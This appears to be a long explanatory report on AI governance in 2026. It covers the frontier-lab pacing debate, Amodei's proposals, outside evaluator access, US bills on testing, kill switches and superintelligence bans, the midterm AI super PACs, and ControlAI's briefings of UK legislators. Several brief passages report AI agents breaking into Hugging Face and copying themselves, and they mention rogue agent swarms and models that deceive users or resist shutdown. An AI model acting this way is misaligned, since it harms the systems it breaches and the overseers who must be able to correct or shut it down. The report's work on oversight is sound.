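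On 28 July employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The signatories warned that AI research was close to automating itself and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

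The employees asked for much less than the six-month halt demanded in the open letter of March 2023. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the distinction between preparing to slow down and actually slowing down, because people could sign without agreeing that the time had come. The drawback is that OpenAI could also support the letter without changing anything that summer. It said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

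The staff letter put pressure on Washington rather than on the signatories' employers, the normal target of such letters. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

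Axios and Martin both describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A company in that position can refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely ask for a rule that slows everyone. But a company that doesn't want to slow down and expects no rule can make the same request without giving anything up, so no one can tell from the request alone whether a company is sincere.

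### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that went further than the letter. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that were just as badly aligned but more capable might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

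He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little to learn from studying their alignment. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers a question he had left open in Davos, where he wanted more time but didn't say how anyone would use it.

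He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

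A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Having evaluators inside a company doesn't slow development, but it makes a promise about pace possible to check. Making that promise is part of the second step, which Amodei said would be "legally challenging" in part and would require government support. In Davos, he had been confident that he and Hassabis could work it out between themselves. He still thought companies should set standards voluntarily while they waited for laws, the Indian Express reports.

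His position on China had changed less. He still wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese developers, and to protect American models better against theft. But in Davos he had presented an embargo as the condition for slowing down, and now he committed Anthropic to taking the first step without waiting for anyone.

### The replies, and an accord without a speed limit

According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within twenty-four hours. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and promised that the company would also give evaluators employee-like access. Hassabis, who also expressed support, had already called for an international body to set standards for new models. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed that idea.

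Musk first replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects people from criminals who would misuse the model, but it does nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company, where a model the public never sees can help build the next one. Amodei worried mainly about what happens before a release, so Musk agreed with his call to slow down but set aside most of the reason for it.

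Only Altman, of the three rivals, promised something specific, and the step he promised would slow development the least. The second step needed the government, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and concludes that the industry was afraid but governments were not.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and Amodei later welcomed it as support for steps similar to his first. However, an outside auditor may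 see much less than an evaluator who works in the building, and none of the three measures limits how fast a company develops its models. The accord matters because it includes Meta and Nvidia, which had not backed Amodei's essay in its first days.

### What became of the pledges

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators within five weeks, though with restrictions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

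The negotiations had been harder than the essay suggested. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information about how a company builds a model may be what an evaluator needs to judge its risks, so secrecy and outside review will keep conflicting. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's approval to publish. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a later post by thezvi, calls the original commitment excellent but says it has not entirely "survived contact with reality".

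Even so, under the arrangement METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Until then, the public had mostly had to take the companies' word for this acceleration, which Amodei gave as his first reason for alarm.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He wanted a law that would require risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. The most original part is the speed limit, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would give people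 time to study each model before it helps design its successor.

Anthropic adopted its own wait, but only for 14 days and with an exemption for safety research. It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models.

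The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the plan in the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he decided that the lower speed should have been 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposes that six more generations of models stand between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

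These totals are upper limits, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Still, they show that the proposed law might provide the time Amodei says he needs, while his company's own version would fall far short. He calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step. One test of that is whether Anthropic lengthens the wait if Congress does nothing.

The other companies' support is harder to find in their conduct. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Four releases in about five weeks don't look like the result of a decision to slow down, though release dates are an imperfect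 guide to how fast a company is working, since it may have finished the models months earlier.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined in. He wrote in an essay that superintelligence was arriving, that people might lose control of it, and that the industry should take "meaningfully different actions" from its present course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the essay but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Fithian suggested stopping the training of frontier models immediately and negotiating with China. Wang made no commitment, though his position was fairly strong for an executive of a company that had declined to comment on the staff letter in July.

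### Are the warnings self-serving?

Many people suspect that the companies have other motives, such as wanting rules that would keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour those that can pay "armies of lawyers" and would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

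The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost more, relative to income, for a small developer trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic's February policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but the company could still benefit if lawmakers ignore that advice. The charge fits the waiting period less well. Anthropic applies its own version to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would delay the leader and give the followers time to catch up.

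Thezvi's extracts from the second essay show that Amodei also thinks a federal law should generally be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that sought regulation mainly for its own comfort would be expected to ask for a single national rule and immunity for those who follow it. These positions don't prove that Amodei is disinterested, but they count against the simplest version of the accusation.

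Some also suspect that the warnings are advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's second essay came out 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after the first essay and two more ten days before the listing. When the delay made headlines, its shares rose about 7 per cent.

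The blog's author notes that an index provider was adding Anthropic's shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, as something that could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. METR's staff may also be able to confirm when training starts, which would answer part of the complaint.

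Investors did not always reward the warnings. AI shares fell after the first calls for a slowdown in September, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing. Martin sees the stock market as a strong incentive against restraint, because both companies were seeking valuations of more than a trillion dollars. He also cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027, which gives the whole economy a stake. On this view, the companies have more reason to play down the danger than to exaggerate it. Musk still declared that Amodei was right, though Outlook India notes that xAI had already raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

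The size of the sacrifice is a better test than the timing. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google. Those figures also weaken what he said in Davos, since a lead of some months over China leaves room to slow down somewhat without an embargo, as Anthropic has now done.

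An earlier delay was longer and attracted less attention. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If that is right, the company began to accept a competitive disadvantage in the same month that it withdrew its promise to do so. This fits its new policy, under which it takes precautions while it has a lead. It would also mean that Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was better than its promises that year, though outsiders know the size of the lead mainly from Amodei.

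The most serious suspicion is that the companies use their warnings to excuse further racing. Amodei has long argued that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which removes part of the reason for staying in front. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for speed as well as the race to the top, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

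Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote. Before February, Anthropic had tied a similar promise to thresholds that outsiders could read and debate, though the company found them hard to apply. The new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Hubinger said in September that they still had no plan for superintelligent systems.

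## The US Congress: from the 2023 hearings to the 2026 midterms

The speed limit that Amodei asked for in November 2026 would need an act of Congress. He testified to Congress about the dangers of AI in July 2023, two months after Sam Altman did. Since then, members of both parties have written bills about losing control of AI, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping the states from regulating AI. But Congress has not passed a law restraining frontier model developers.

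### What senators asked in 2023

Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened with a recording of AI imitating his voice, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, spoke of what AI would mean for "elections, jobs, and security", as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman said government regulation would be "critical to mitigate the risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023).

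*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Blumenthal reminded Altman he had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then said that his industry could do significant harm to the world.

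John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and to say what rules they would make. Altman proposed outside audits, tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and an agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal opposed a moratorium, arguing that America's adversaries would not pause.

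The July hearing dealt with loss of control directly. The forum post *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* notes that a surprising amount of the hearing was about existential risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". His opening statement is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023). He wanted every system to have a kill switch, to be used if the system copied itself or broke into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face three years later.

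Bengio and Amodei both asked for regulation but disagreed about competition between states. Bengio saw this rivalry as part of the danger, and wanted research on defences against rogue AI to take place in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight so that it would not feed an arms race. Amodei was most worried that models would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. He saw an American lead as part of the protection against AI's dangers, and his first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips so that the United States could keep that lead.

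Blumenthal said the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Hawley asked what would happen to the chip supply if China invaded Taiwan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) shows that he also entered into the record a newspaper article about the toll on workers who cleaned up ChatGPT's training data. At this stage, he was mostly concerned with what large companies do to people.

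### China becomes the main argument

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for the whole Senate, where senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners. One of the last two was about "doomsday scenarios" and the other about national security.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap called *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. Schumer argued that China would get ahead if it invested heavily and America did not. In the chapter on national security, the senators encouraged committees to define AGI, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and then design a policy, but they took no position of their own on the risk.

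Republicans controlled the Senate by May 2025, when Altman returned to testify at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired it, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than copy European regulation. Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, now said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

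That month the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Few of the 99 senators were voting out of concern about loss of control. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final opposition with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, was worried about children and musicians, and others disliked Washington overriding the states. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican from Georgia who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, came closer to that concern. She wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and she thought it dangerous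 to restrict the states. The vote showed that invoking China was not enough to win over Republicans when they had other reasons to vote no.

### A bill to test the most powerful models

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would put the phrase "loss-of-control scenario" into federal law. It would cover any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would work as follows:

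1. The Department of Energy sets up a testing programme within 90 days, including classified tests by people trying to break the model's safeguards.
2. The developer must take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights.
3. Nobody may release such a system without complying. The fine is at least $1 million a day.
4. Officials give the developer a report on the risks and suggest ways to contain them.
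5. Within 360 days the energy secretary recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its staff would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", which is surprising in a bill by a conservative Republican.

The bill would give American officials the model weights, which their British counterparts had asked for in 2023 but lacked the power to demand. But it sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that hands over everything and receives an alarming report could still release the model. The ban also applies only to releases outside the company, so a developer could keep using an untested model to build the next one, where Amodei now sees the greatest danger. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $365 million, less than 4 per cent of the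 revenue that Amodei gave for Anthropic in 2025.

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. Its definition covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which chatbots do every day. Collecting data on small failures makes sense for a testing programme, but an official report that listed many "loss-of-control scenarios" could mislead readers who took the phrase literally.

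The bill addresses race dynamics better than a voluntary promise would, because every company selling in the American market would face the same test. It would not bind a Chinese laboratory that sold its models elsewhere.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Almost a year later, its sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about AI's ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". The same two senators had much more success with a bill to keep AI companion chatbots away from minors. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, with bereaved parents in the room, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Senators had met people harmed by chatbots,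 while the harm that the evaluation bill addressed was still mostly a forecast.

### From the Statement on Superintelligence to a proposed ban

Three weeks after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen.

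The institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023. This time it asked for a ban, but only on systems that did not yet exist, so a signatory could support it and keep using ChatGPT. The statement did not say who would judge the consensus, who would enforce the ban, or what to do if China ignored it. Leaving out these difficult questions probably made it easier for people as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice to sign, but legislators would have to answer them.

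In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, tried to supply them in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt all work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department had a full staff and had made safety rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The halt would cover even fine-tuning. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

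Sanders and Casar went further than the statement because their ban on superintelligence would be permanent, unlike the pause. They would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the definition, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Existing models can already do both to some degree. If either ability were enough by itself, the bill would ban systems that companies are selling now, so a court would need to know how the criteria combine. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many skills becomes too much.

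### September 2026: who should pay, and who should decide

Hinton gave lawmakers a closed briefing that September, the same month Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Hinton soon said publicly that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, and Sanders cited him when demanding a ban.

The most powerful Republicans were divided. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the majority leader, John Thune, was discussing a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A Senate aide and a lobbyist said the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, and send in government auditors. Thune thought Congress could guard against the worst threats without harming "our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress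 should "not smother American innovation", then sent members home for six weeks. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

Thune and Johnson both spoke of competition, but they drew different conclusions from it. Thune's position allows any rule that causes little delay, but not one that slows American companies, such as Amodei's waiting period. Johnson's argument is strongest against a rule that burdens developers without improving safety. Neither man said what the United States would gain by being the first to build a system it could not control.

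Hawley had meanwhile opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported, and on 30 September he chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI". Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that agents could now do work that would take human experts days. Agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies rely on other AI systems to do it, as Krishnan (2026) recounts in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. This is the passive kind of loss of control, and senators heard it described as ordinary practice. At the hearing, Blumenthal dismissed the previous day's "morally binding" White House accord, arguing that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

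Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their agents do. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also refused to let the companies help write the rules or to exempt them from competition law.

His approach has good precedents in the older industries that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It would suit a case like Hugging Face, where there is a victim and a financial loss. It suits a catastrophe less well, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a court can act only after the harm is done. Hawley's refusal to relax competition law also creates a problem for Amodei's second step, in which companies agree on how fast to advance. Both men want the government to restrain AI companies,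 but Hawley regards such an agreement as collusion.

Other members made smaller cross-party proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would make companies maintain a working way to shut down their systems, much as Russell had suggested in 2023. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend even the internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", which covers the gap in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the original draft would have barred some state laws for three years in exchange, and that one safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.

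### Two funds and an election

Supporters and opponents of regulation also spent heavily on the midterm elections of 3 November, mainly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited money on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for the two largest networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
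|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races and Public First 59 per cent, but these figures are weak evidence of whose money worked better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis of official records.

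The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost even though the side that wanted regulation had outspent its opponents by almost two to one, so industry money alone doesn't explain his defeat. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

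Leading the Future also lost support as a result. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said he would not give again. In the autumn, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

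Most Republicans whom AI committees backed lost, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the outcome a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans lost almost everywhere that night, including some whom Public First had supported. The clearest gain for Public First's side is that Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, will take House seats in January.

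Voters' views are harder to interpret. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that "AI and data centers" had been a crucial or major factor in their choice, but that answer combines fear of superintelligence with complaints about electricity bills. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that power costs and noise drive much of the opposition to data centres. A few candidates did mention the larger danger. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate from Georgia, talked of technology magnates who "build bunkers" while warning that their own products could cause human extinction.

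Some candidates backed by the industry still warned about AI or supported regulating it. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, said that AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, elected governor of Florida after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, endorsed the state regulations its funders opposed.

The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence from the first day of the new Congress. A man with terminal lung cancer replied, asking her to reconsider because AI might help researchers save his life. The bill's supporters need an answer to that objection, which has nothing to do with China. When Alexandr Wang of Meta published his warning later in the month, Ansari said that action "can't wait until 2027". Sanders asked why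 Congress would not do everything in its power when leading scientists feared AI "becoming independent of human control", as Common Dreams reported. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, responded to the argument that China would build superintelligence anyway. He said that China was worried too and that it was "a loser attitude" to give up early on diplomacy.

### What is law in December 2026

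Congress has passed laws that touch on AI, but none requires developers to prevent loss of control. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 deals with intimate images, including faked ones. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 governs how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study more advanced systems, including AGI. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still reported an absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

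The main proposals stood as follows at the start of December. Details of the latest changes come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Proposal | Main demand | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Federal testing before release | Sponsors sought a Senate vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Obernolte) | Audits, incident reports and emergency stop orders | Trahan is rewriting it; Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |
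| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | A working way to shut down AI systems | Lieu plans to press for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A pause, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
| Chip limits in the new defence bill | No sales of the most advanced chips to China | Under negotiation |

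Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trahan's new draft would let stronger state laws stand and would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, though some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

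Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if all of them voted together, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Those votes will be hard to find for a bill that makes American companies wait while Republican leaders judge every proposal by its effect on the race.

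The chip limits have the best chance of passing soon, because Johnson and Jeffries both support adding restrictions to the defence bill. The limits would delay a competitor without imposing requirements on American laboratories, and nothing Congress has passed would make a company use the longer lead to work on safety.

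## The UK Parliament: a campaign that briefs legislators one by one

Since late 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has asked members of the UK's legislatures to take a public stand on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The campaign has relied mostly on emails and 45-minute meetings, while the two sides in the United States spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections. About three ControlAI staff work on it, and by May 2026 they had collected 125 signatures. By the end of November the prime minister was warning about loss of control, but his government had not introduced the law on frontier AI that Labour promised in 2024.

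### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads the campaign's work in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she recounts that she began by looking for members with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she wrote to others without an introduction and kept writing until they answered. Two staff members usually give the briefing, then ask the legislator to publicly support a statement and to suggest colleagues who might want a meeting.

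García Martínez gives the full text of the statement in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Supporters first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They then say that specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, but that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". Finally, they call on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

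Staff and MPs who saw a draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". People did sign, and the wording makes that easier. On extinction, supporters endorse only the fact that eminent people have called it a priority, which anyone can check. They make the claim about security themselves, but it concerns systems that don't exist yet. In the third part, a Labour MP asks the government to do what it had already said it would do. The statement contains no mention of a race between companies or states and no call for a ban. ControlAI began pressing for a ban later, once it had a coalition.

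### What legislators knew and what they asked

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the legislators she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT now and then, for instance to help write a speech. One member of staff told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several legislators said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

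She found that telling people "AI poses an extinction risk" put the burden of proof on her, a stranger. So she shows them the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and lets them read the names of the signatories, who include Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. ControlAI is using these signatures to argue for binding rules on the signatories' own companies.

Some legislators reply that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. ControlAI's staff answer that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in shares for the same reason. This is a good answer about motive, though sincere people can still be wrong. Another legislator was sure a company's board would stop a dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez asks people who think this whether boards always work perfectly. She could also point out that a board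 may see the danger and carry on because it expects a competitor to carry on, as Amodei argued in Davos.

One memorable phrase she suggests is that AI is "grown, not built", because engineers train it on data instead of writing it line by line. Legislators were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed the models that deceived their users or resisted shutdown. She also has to explain that a system needn't be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

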